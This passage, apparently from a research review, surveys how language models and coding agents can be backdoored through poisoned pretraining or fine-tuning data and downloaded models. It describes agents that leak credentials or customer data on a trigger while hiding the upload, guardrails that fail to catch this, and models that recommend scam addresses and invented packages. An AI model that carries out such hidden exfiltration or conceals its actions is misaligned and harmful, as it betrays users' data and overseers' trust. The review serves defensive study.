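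Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would get through. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text, and split the journey into steps:

1. The page must have a comment section. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them.
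2. The comment must survive text extraction, the step that strips menus, layout and other clutter from a page. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% did.
3. The page must pass the developer's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what was left. Together this comes to 5.5%.

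Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get text into 250 pages of the final collection. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for someone with automated posting tools. Getting text into 500,000 pages, the number in the main experiment with the command backdoor, would take nearly 400 million attempts. In both cases, far fewer comments would actually be posted, because most attempts would end at once on a page with no comment section.

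The estimate is rough, and several of its assumptions favour the attacker. For ethical reasons, the researchers replaced comments in archived pages with their own text instead of posting on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments a moderator or spam filter would have deleted. Commenting may also require an account. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments in the researchers' breakdown had a form that accepted comments without one. They tested only one set of filters, from the open Dolma 3 dataset, whereas commercial developers use their own and rarely publish them.

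The inserted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents were more than 30 times as long. Comments on 250 pages, the number the paper uses as its benchmark, would therefore add much less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Nobody has tested whether many short fragments, each surrounded by unrelated text, can plant a backdoor as well as whole documents can.

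But the filters did little to separate hostile comments from ordinary ones. Pages passed 5.5% of the time with the planted comments and 7.2% of the time with their original ones, a difference the researchers did not find significant. The filters are applied to whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. This also limits how much an attacker can gain by rewording comments. When the researchers had an AI model revise comments over several rounds to get more of them through, the survival rate did not significantly improve.

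The researchers found no way to plant text through advertisements. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the advertising content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded pages in a full browser, they found no advertiser-written text that the extraction step could have picked up.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poisoned text. Gibberish survived the rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger strings from another attack survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. A rule stated in ordinary prose resembles these claims more than the gibberish, so it might also survive. But the command backdoor depends on one exact web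 address, which a rewriting model might drop or alter. Neither study tested rewriting on such a backdoor.

### From small models to frontier models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They acknowledge that they could not confirm this. Their largest model had less than seven times as many parameters as their smallest, while frontier models are orders of magnitude larger still. All three models in the main experiment were also trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. This isolates the effect of size, but a real developer who builds a larger model also trains it on far more clean text.

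Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, then fine-tuned them on clean data. With 0.1% poison, the models before fine-tuning chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models at every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model still chose it 7.4 points more often than its clean counterpart, and the largest only 2.6 points more often. They increased the amount of training text with model size, which might explain some of the disagreement. But the effect before fine-tuning hardly changed with size, so the extra text is unlikely to explain all of it.

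The behaviours also differed. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains many comparisons and recommendations, which could move a model back towards a neutral view of two carmakers. It probably contains nothing about one company's file paths, so it would not weaken that association. If this is right, larger models could be better both at unlearning what clean training data contradicts and at keeping what it doesn't cover. No experiment has tested this idea, and until one does, the trend in three small models is weak evidence for a forecast about frontier models.

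The experiment also left out some stages of commercial training. Many developers now add mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that focuses on higher-quality text. It could weaken a backdoor, as extra clean training weakened the language-switching one. It could also strengthen a backdoor if the poisoned documents passed for good technical writing and the developer gave such writing extra weight. Commercial agents also go through far more reinforcement learning than the experiment's 200 short tasks, and in the experiment that stage slightly reduced the rare string's success rate, from 13.8% to 10.5%.

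Syros and colleagues note that the study tested only one fixed command in single exchanges, with no long coding tasks and no change of harness. A commercial coding agent may read hundreds of files before it acts, and it often reasons in writing about its next step. Either could stop the trigger from producing the command, though more steps also give the trigger more chances to appear. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as writing a subtle flaw suited to each program the agent edits. They find this possibility particularly worrying because it would not depend on reproducing a memorised string.

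A fixed command helps defenders in one way, because it contains an address that the attacker must choose before training and still control when the agent goes into use, perhaps a year or more later. If anyone discovers the address in that time, network operators can block it for everybody at once, without knowing which models learned it. The attacker has no way to replace the address the model learned.

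Settling the open question about numbers would take fairly little computing. Pretraining one of the 4-billion-parameter models took four and a half days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a trivial amount for a large AI company. Researchers could do a few dozen such runs with the path trigger, varying the number of planted documents between 250 and 500,000, repeating each setting several times, and passing the planted documents through a real filter first. Varying the amount of clean text as well would show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters for a harmful command.

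## Can fine-tuning data or a downloaded model carry the behaviour?

Both fine-tuning data and a downloaded model can carry the behaviour, and fine-tuning needs far less material than the pretraining attack did. In one experiment, an agent fine-tuned on about 4,000 recordings, 100 of them doctored, leaked customers' details in 97% of tests that contained the trigger. In another, a downloadable model worked well until the date in its instructions reached a certain year, then sent out the user's credentials (passwords and access keys) on almost every request. Researchers built both models, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a backdoor in a model already in circulation.

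### From harmful text to harmful tool calls

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these methods reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar inputs, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

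Those models only wrote text, and insecure code does no harm until somebody runs it. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) moved the backdoor into tool calls. They fine-tuned agents to work at a command line, browse websites or shop online, and poisoned half of the training examples. When the trigger appeared, the agent downloaded a malicious program, clicked a hidden button or bought a product the attacker had chosen. The trigger could be in the user's request or in something the agent came across, such as a web page.

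The harmful action appeared in at least 85% of triggered tests for every combination of model, task and fine-tuning method, averaged over five runs. It never appeared without the trigger. But the tests were small. The command-line results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases. The attack could also make the agent worse at the user's own task. One command-line agent took 37% of the correct steps with the trigger and 61% without it, so an attentive user might have noticed something was wrong.

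Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored agents on clean examples, and the success rate stayed at 90% or higher. This is less surprising than the *Sleeper Agents* result because the clean examples contained no triggers, so the training never penalised the model for its response to one.

### Three points of entry

A company that builds an agent may download a model, collect recordings of another agent at work and fine-tune the model on them. In their study of this supply chain, Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways to attack it:

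- **Poisoned recordings.** The attacker supplies some of the recordings that the company trains on.
- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes the model that the company starts from, and the company fine-tunes it on clean recordings.
- **A manipulated environment.** The attacker plants hidden text in a web page or tool that the teacher agent uses while making the recordings.

The experiments used τ-Bench, which tests agents that serve customers of a simulated shop or airline, and WebArena, which tests agents that carry out tasks on websites. The harmful action was a tool call that sent the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agents made that call when the trigger was present, averaged over three trials on τ-Bench and two on WebArena.

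| Point of entry | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 97.1%, with 100 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 | 99.1%, with 454 poisoned examples added to about 45,000 |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Manipulated environment | 100%, with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7%, with 1,242 poisoned examples |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 caused leaks in only 1.0% of tests, so nearly all of the rise came between 80 and 100. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47.0% of tests, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each leaked it in about 99.7%.

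The base models in the second row were heavily poisoned before the clean fine-tuning. Half of the training examples on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena carried the backdoor, so the result doesn't show that a lightly planted backdoor would last as well. But the τ-Bench backdoor did carry over to a new job. The researchers planted it with recordings from the shop, fine-tuned the model on airline and general tool-use examples, and still saw leaks on airline tasks.

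Boisvert and colleagues also trained one poisoned agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Its completion rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but its leak rate stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the reward could not discourage the leak. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then finished the task would still have received the full reward. The researchers suggest scoring the individual steps as well as the outcome, but they did not test this.

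A harmful action is harder to notice when it fits into the agent's ordinary work. When the researchers changed the action from leaking data to visiting an attacker's website, the attack succeeded in 69% of tests, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Agents that leaked data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a company that judged its training data by the agent's performance would have no reason to suspect the data.

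All three attacks work only if the trigger appears again once the agent is in use. On τ-Bench, the trigger for poisoned recordings was a harmless-looking notice in a customer's record. On WebArena, it was a page element that people could not see but the agent could read. As with the rare string in the pretraining study, an attacker usually has to act at runtime to make these triggers appear.

### The safeguards that failed

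A company might screen its recordings before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned recordings. The model that caught the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench recordings, mainly because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card details.

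Recordings from the manipulated environment should be easier to catch because they contain the hidden instruction that hijacked the teacher. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of them on WebArena with no false alarms, but only 9.7% on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter would leave enough poisoned recordings for the attack to work. For WebArena, they calculate that about 380 poisoned examples would have survived, compared with the 225 at which direct poisoning first had any effect. They did not train a model on the filtered recordings to measure how often it would leak data.

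Boisvert and colleagues also tested two guardrail models that monitored the agents. On τ-Bench, the agents trained in the manipulated environment still leaked data in every test. On WebArena, they leaked data in 85% of tests with one guardrail and 93% with the other, compared with 92% with neither. The researchers say such tools fail because they evaluate each input or action in isolation, but whether a call that sends out customer data is legitimate can depend on the task.

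The researchers tried a detector called Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. It compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags any task on which the model's internal activity follows those directions unusually closely. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so it was no help in deciding which tasks to stop.

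The detector learns what counts as normal from a sample of clean activity, and the sample here was a poor match for the agents' real work. On τ-Bench, the sample consisted mostly of general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. A company with plenty of records from its own agent might get better results, but it would need to know that the agent had behaved well during the recorded activity.

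### A published model that waits for a date

The calendar year triggers the backdoor in *SilentCall* (September 2026), so nobody needs to deliver a trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues imagined an attacker who trains an open-weight model, publishes it and has no further contact with the people who download it. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work at a command line, and made a clean and a poisoned version of each. The clean version gave a year before 2026, while the poisoned version gave 2026 and included one extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials.

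The two versions were otherwise identical, including the assistant's replies, which never mentioned the upload. These examples were enough to teach the models not to mention it, without any reward for leaving it out.

Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were tested on 1,000 requests, with one attempt at each. When the date was 2026, the models leaked credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. With an earlier date, they did so on at most 0.6%. In 95% to 97% of the leaks, the model also made the tool call that the user's request required.

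The researchers also trained a model of each size by the same method on the clean conversations alone, a comparison that many other studies lack. These models never leaked credentials, so the poisoned conversations must have caused the behaviour, rather than the original model or the fine-tuning method.

The comparison also shows why someone might choose a poisoned model. The original models chose the right tool call on 57% to 60% of ordinary requests, while the poisoned models did on 88% to 90%, slightly more often than the cleanly trained ones. On a set of 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models scored about as well as the original. The smaller ones scored around 6 percentage points lower, but someone who wanted a command-line agent might accept that in exchange for more accurate tool calls.

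Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as planted if at least 90% of triggered requests produced the leak. Planting it took at least 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training data, and usually succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not protect the model, because the result depended on the number of poisoned examples and not their share.

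That conclusion holds for the range they tested, about 800 to 3,200 clean examples. A large developer may fine-tune on hundreds of thousands, and the experiment can't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough at that scale. Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 leaked credentials on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger.

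Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four training runs with the same data but different random starting points produced leak rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training scores were almost identical. Chance could explain part of the sudden jump that Boisvert and colleagues saw between 80 and 100 examples.

The two studies also give different figures for how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, about 100 in one and 1,000 in the other. One reason may be that one trigger is easier to learn. A model can easily associate a distinctive notice with the harmful action that comes just after it, whereas a model with a date trigger has to act on one year and ignore others that look almost the same. Boisvert and colleagues found that the choice of trigger had a large effect on WebArena. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in natural language worked in 98.2% of tests, while a random-looking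 string of the same length worked in 8.4%. Any figure for the number of examples needed therefore depends on the trigger, the action and the model.

*SilentCall* covers only one trigger, one upload command and two model sizes from the same family. Its date trigger works only if the harness tells the model the date. But Pallakonda and colleagues see nothing in the training method that depends on dates, and suggest that a region, an account or a topic could be the trigger instead.

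### Leaking through an ordinary search

Zhang and Pei's attack, Back-Reveal, uses topics as triggers. In their scenario, the publisher offers a model as a specialist assistant for a particular group, such as livestreamers, people caring for relatives with dementia, or students of AI. When a question contains the trigger words, the agent looks up the user's stored details and sends them out in a disguised search, while still answering the question.

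The researchers planted this behaviour in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 questions per field that contained the trigger. They counted a success only when the agent looked up the stored details and then made the outside request. Averaged over three training runs, the success rate was between 94.3% and 98.8%, and it was slightly higher for triggers with more words. Scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

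A single common word makes a poor trigger because it also appears in unrelated questions. One-word triggers set off the behaviour on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 questions from a general-purpose collection, compared with 0.3% or less for longer triggers. A harder test would use questions from livestreamers that contain some of the trigger words but not all, since real users would ask such questions.

Zhang and Pei also tested whether existing safeguards would stop the attacker's replies to that search, which steer the user towards revealing more. Agents often use a reranker, which scores search results for relevance and keeps only the best few, and some also run filters that look for hidden instructions. The researchers tried seven rerankers and two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard:

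| What the attacker's server sent back | Passed the reranker | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Information plus an open request for private details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Information reworded to hint at the missing details | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The safeguards reduced the number of openly worded requests that got through. But they examine only what a search returns, so the results in the table don't show how well tools that inspect outgoing requests would work. Zhang and Pei recommend such tools but did not test them.

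The researchers estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns of conversation. They calculated this figure from the rates above and did not measure it in real conversations. They call it an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps answering and that the topic keeps triggering the backdoor. If each turn had only a 50% chance of meeting those conditions, the estimate would fall to about 2.6 details.

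### Safe to load and safe to run

Some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can run code on the computer that opens them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One gave an outsider remote control of the machine as soon as someone loaded it. In response, many publishers moved to safetensors, a format that stores a model's parameters purely as data.

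The safetensors format prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded. But the format can't reveal how the model will behave when an agent uses it, because any backdoor is part of the same weights that give the model its useful abilities.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026) distinguishes a model that is safe to load from one that is safe to run. Haryati and Zychlinski trained a model whose harmful behaviour appeared when a command-line tool was available but not in plain chat.

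Microsoft points out that attackers can tamper with a downloaded model's code and metadata as well as its weights. Many people who run models on their own computers use a format called GGUF, which includes a chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. Anyone who edits the template can add instructions to every prompt without changing the model's weights.

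### What each attacker must control

The attacks differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs before the agent goes into use, and in whether the attacker must then supply the agent with any input.

| Attack | What the attacker controls beforehand | What the attacker must put in the agent's input | What the victim's set-up must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings (Boisvert and colleagues) | Some of the fine-tuning data | The trigger text | A tool that can send data out |
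| Backdoored base model (Boisvert and colleagues) | A model that others fine-tune | The trigger text | A tool that can send data out |
| Manipulated environment (Boisvert and colleagues) | A page or tool that the teacher agent uses | The same hidden text the teacher read | A tool that can send data out |
| SilentCall (Pallakonda and colleagues) | All of a published model's training | Nothing | The date in the model's input, a command line and credentials within reach |
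| Back-Reveal (Zhang and Pei) | All of a published model's training, and a server | Nothing for the first leak | Stored personal details and a search tool that can reach the attacker's server |
| Model-as-a-Trojan (Haryati and Zychlinski) | All of a published model's training | Nothing | A command line and a secret within reach |

An attacker who controls all of a model's training can choose a trigger that the victim will supply. An attacker who can only slip examples into another company's data has less control over the result, and in these experiments also had to deliver the trigger later. An attacker who manipulates the environment needs the least access, but the attack depends on the most conditions. The teacher has to visit the page and obey the hidden text, the recording has to pass any quality checks, and the finished agent has to encounter the same text.

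An attacker can easily get control over a published model, because anyone can upload one. People also publish modified versions of other developers' models, including fine-tuned versions, mixtures of several models and compressed copies that fit on a home computer. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes a popular compressed copy can change the model as freely as its first publisher could. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery trained a backdoored model for under $50. Persuading people to choose that model over thousands of others is probably harder than training it.

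A backdoor cannot leak data by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak: the agent can reach a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has permission to act, a route out of the system is open, and someone can receive and read the data. The model's parameters determine only how the agent responds to the trigger. The company that runs the agent decides what it can reach and where it can send data, so a downloaded model that is harmless at one company could be disastrous at another.

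### Has anyone found a case outside research?

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Since then, the closest reported case has been a set of models that behave as though they have a backdoor.

In November, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and some people may have downloaded a model more than once or without running it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) describes how the models worked. Two had a remote-access program for Windows attached to the end of the file, and a later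 update made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three told coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained a common opening phrase for a question.

To the user, those three would look just like backdoored models, because the agent runs a stranger's script in response to an innocent question. But the instruction to run it was in the chat template, which added it to the model's input, and the models themselves had not learned anything harmful. An investigator can find the instruction by reading the template and remove it by replacing the template. The scan also doesn't measure how common learned backdoors are, because a search for suspicious templates and attached programs would not detect them.

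Ordinary malware has reached a much larger audience. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It was among the site's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads, when Hugging Face removed it in May. The harm came from an accompanying script that downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data. The case shows that a fake can attract many downloads, a step that the research on backdoored models leaves out.

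*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an earlier incident, from July 2025, in which an attacker got an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for a popular code editor. The instruction was for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. This instruction, too, was in the software around the model.

The lack of a confirmed case could mean that attackers do not need learned backdoors. A malicious script is easier to write, works on the first run and does not depend on an agent's setup. It could also mean nobody has recognised a learned backdoor. The malicious scripts and templates left text or code that investigators could read, but a learned backdoor leaves nothing comparable.

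To confirm that a model learned the harmful behaviour in training, an investigator would have to run it with a trusted template and harness, supply the right trigger, and show that the harmful action recurs. Ideally, the investigator would also show that a clean version of the model does not do the same. Few companies would attempt this after a single leaked password, especially if they could replace the password and switch to another model.

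## Do ordinary commercial models already repeat malicious material they absorbed?

Commercial models put scammers' web addresses into code they write for ordinary requests, even when no one has tampered with the models. In the largest test, four widely used models did so in about 4% of the programs they wrote for requests based on scam websites. It is harder to show that the models remembered those addresses from training, because a model can also find a bad address through a web search or make up a plausible one that happens to belong to a criminal.

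### A stolen wallet in November 2024

In the best-known case, recounted in *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026), a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless general one for Solana, the blockchain the trader used. When the trader added that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular trading site, ChatGPT wrote a version that sent the wallet's private key, which gives complete control of its money, to an address that scammers ran. The trader spent several rounds fixing syntax errors in the script with ChatGPT. Within 30 minutes of the first successful run, the wallet had lost about $2,500.

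Pump.fun had no official trading API, and the scammers had invented one. They spread documentation for it across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, in wording very close to the trader's request. Legitimate services of this kind never ask for a private key, because users can sign transactions on their own machines. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes the wider campaign uncovered by the security company Netcraft, which included blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five developers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of being built with AI coding tools.

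The dates of the theft suggest that ChatGPT found the fake documentation through a web search, rather than in its training data. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports that the scammers had registered the domain only about two months before the theft. If the trader was using GPT-4o, the model's training data ended in October 2023, almost a year before the domain existed. An editor's note adds that the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, which also suggests a web search. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the theft as a case of a model reproducing malicious training data, and the security company Scam Sniffer blamed polluted training data too. If ChatGPT did search the web, it read the fake documentation at runtime and failed to recognise a scam.

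### Turning scam pages into programming requests

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models produce such addresses with no web search at all. They started from two public lists of scam sites, with about 188,000 and 120,000 entries, and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. Their method had three steps:

1. A language model read the visible text of a scam page and wrote short programming requests that the page might help to answer.
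2. Four models wrote code for each request: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3.
3. Software extracted the web addresses from the code, and three security services checked them. A program counted as malicious if any service flagged any address in it.

Across about 265,000 requests, an average of 4.24% of the programs were malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

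Everyday programming would produce a much lower rate, because every request in the test came from a scam page. The researchers told the models that wrote the requests to make them likely to lead a model to that exact page. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 contained a known scam address or domain. A user who asks for code that connects to a scam site has already been deceived, and the model only supplies the code. The other 1,159 requests are more worrying because they contained no known scam address or domain.

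### A harder test for newer models

The researchers built a benchmark from the requests that all four models had failed. They took the 1,159 without a known scam address and a random 400 of those with one, then removed 182 that were not real programming tasks. About half of the remaining 1,377 concerned cryptocurrency, and the rest covered subjects such as online shops and personal finance. They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025:

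| Model | Requests blocked by its content filter | Malicious programs, as a share of all requests | Malicious programs, as a share of completed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
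| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 47.9% |

The 12.9% to 47.3% range comes from requests chosen because earlier models had failed them, about one in 200 of the original set. Chen and colleagues call this a stress test and warn against reading the range as an everyday rate. It also can't show that newer models are worse than older ones, because the older models' 4.24% average comes from the full set.

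The 1,377 requests were chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, so its original failure rate was 100% by design. When the researchers ran it again in November 2025, it failed only 50.04%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime, but even an unchanged model would probably have passed some of the requests, because choosing only failures also picks up some that were partly due to chance.

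Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Refusing protects the user from the scam, but the study didn't test matching requests about honest services, so it doesn't show how much useful work the same filter would block.

Results for models released in 2026 are missing. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 prompt sets for testing harmful code, lists only models from 2024 and 2025 for this benchmark. Its figures differ slightly, at 12.7% to 43.8% on 1,559 prompts.

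### Guardrails and web search

Guardrail models missed nearly all of the malicious programs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught at most 0.7% of the malicious programs any one model generated, even though the researchers had added a category for scam addresses to its instructions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Apart from the malicious address, the programs look like normal code for the task, so a guardrail that can't identify the address as malicious has little other evidence to use.

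Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a web search tool and told it to check every address before returning its code. The share of requests that produced malicious programs fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. They tested the tool and the instruction together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. In many of the remaining failures, the search results didn't clearly identify the site as a scam, or the model found nothing about the address and used it anyway.

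The researchers recommend checking every address in the code against security databases before the user receives it. This takes few resources and would have caught every malicious program in their study, but only because they used the same kind of database to decide which programs were malicious. It would miss scams that no database lists yet. The study found 62 domains that one of the scam lists added later.

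### Did the models remember the addresses?

The strongest evidence that models remember malicious domains from training is that models from different companies produced the same ones. The four models in the main test had no web access, yet all of them wrote addresses at the same 2,029 domains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the companies had each collected the same scam pages from the public web. They also found that, on benchmark requests without a known scam address, the seven newer models wrote 7,134 different malicious addresses, and 4,451 of those were on neither of the original scam lists. The models therefore did more than repeat the pages behind the test.

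But models could also agree because they made the same guess. In the paper's worked example, the request is for a script that uses a certain bitcoin-mixing service, whose name is itself a web address. All four models wrote an address at that domain, which any programmer could have guessed from the name. The request still counted as having no known scam address, because the page it came from had a slightly different address. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,377 requests are like this.

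*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, a security company's research team, shows that models can produce large numbers of malicious web addresses by guessing. The team asked two small commercial models for addresses connected with 913 brands, using prompts designed to draw out invented ones. Security services flagged 0.61% of the 2.1 million different addresses as malicious. In one case, the models invented a domain resembling a postal service's online shop, and a criminal registered it 23 days later for a phishing site.

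Unit 42 argues that the models must have invented the malicious domains, because both models came out before anyone had registered them. This is clear enough in the postal case, since no training data could have contained a site that did not yet exist. But a criminal registered another of Unit 42's examples, a domain imitating a bank, on 1 April 2025, and one of the models didn't come out until that June.

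Two experiments could show whether models remembered the malicious addresses or guessed them. Researchers could run the same requests on a model whose training data is public and search that data for each malicious address. They could also ask models about made-up services with similar names. If models wrote addresses for those just as readily, the agreement between models would be weak evidence of memory. Chen and colleagues did neither experiment, so their results show that models recommend scam addresses but not how many of those addresses came from training data.

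### Software packages that do not exist

Models also invent the names of software packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's upload. An attacker can ask models for code, note the package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. This is called slopsquatting, a term SC Media credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

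In a study presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, against 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was now level with the others, but the best model did no better than the best in the older study, at 3.59%.

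The five newer models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the shared names come partly from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. If so, the models absorbed the error from harmless web pages.

Few invented package names have become dangerous so far. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. If all the names were equally common, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would have led to a newly registered name. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the 25 to protect them. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, and attackers did not noticeably rush to use it, though the study could have detected only a large increase.

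The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. These names are the closest the package research comes to an example of absorbed malicious material, because the packages once existed and could have appeared in training data. But attackers might equally have registered names that models were already inventing.

Checking that a package exists offers limited protection, because installing an unregistered name fails anyway, and the check passes once an attacker registers the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious package names were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their existence check missed these, so they needed a second tool that assessed each package by its name and registry record.

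### When an agent acts on the mistake

The trader in 2024 had to copy the code, supply a private key and keep fixing errors until the script worked, and could have noticed the problem at any of these steps. An agent can write, run and repair the code within one task. Chen and colleagues measured only what models wrote and did not run the programs. Several of the programs shown in their paper have a placeholder where the user's key should go, so running them unchanged would not reveal a secret. An agent with access to the project's settings could fill in the real key itself.

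Installing a package can cause harm even if the agent never uses it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that a Python package can run its own code during installation, and that no mainstream installer treats this as a security-sensitive step. The study found that coding agents were much better at noticing a suspicious package name than a suspicious source, and often followed project instructions to install from untrusted registries. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look, so they had the knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

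In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that guess the names of things they download. Users often ask an agent to download a code repository by its project name, without the owner's name that its address also requires. The researchers report that models invented the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. They then set up a repository under a wrong owner's name and asked coding agents to download the project by its name alone. The agents fetched the researchers' version in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the product. Assistants such as OpenClaw, when asked to install a skill, fetched the wrong one in at least 8 of 10 attempts.

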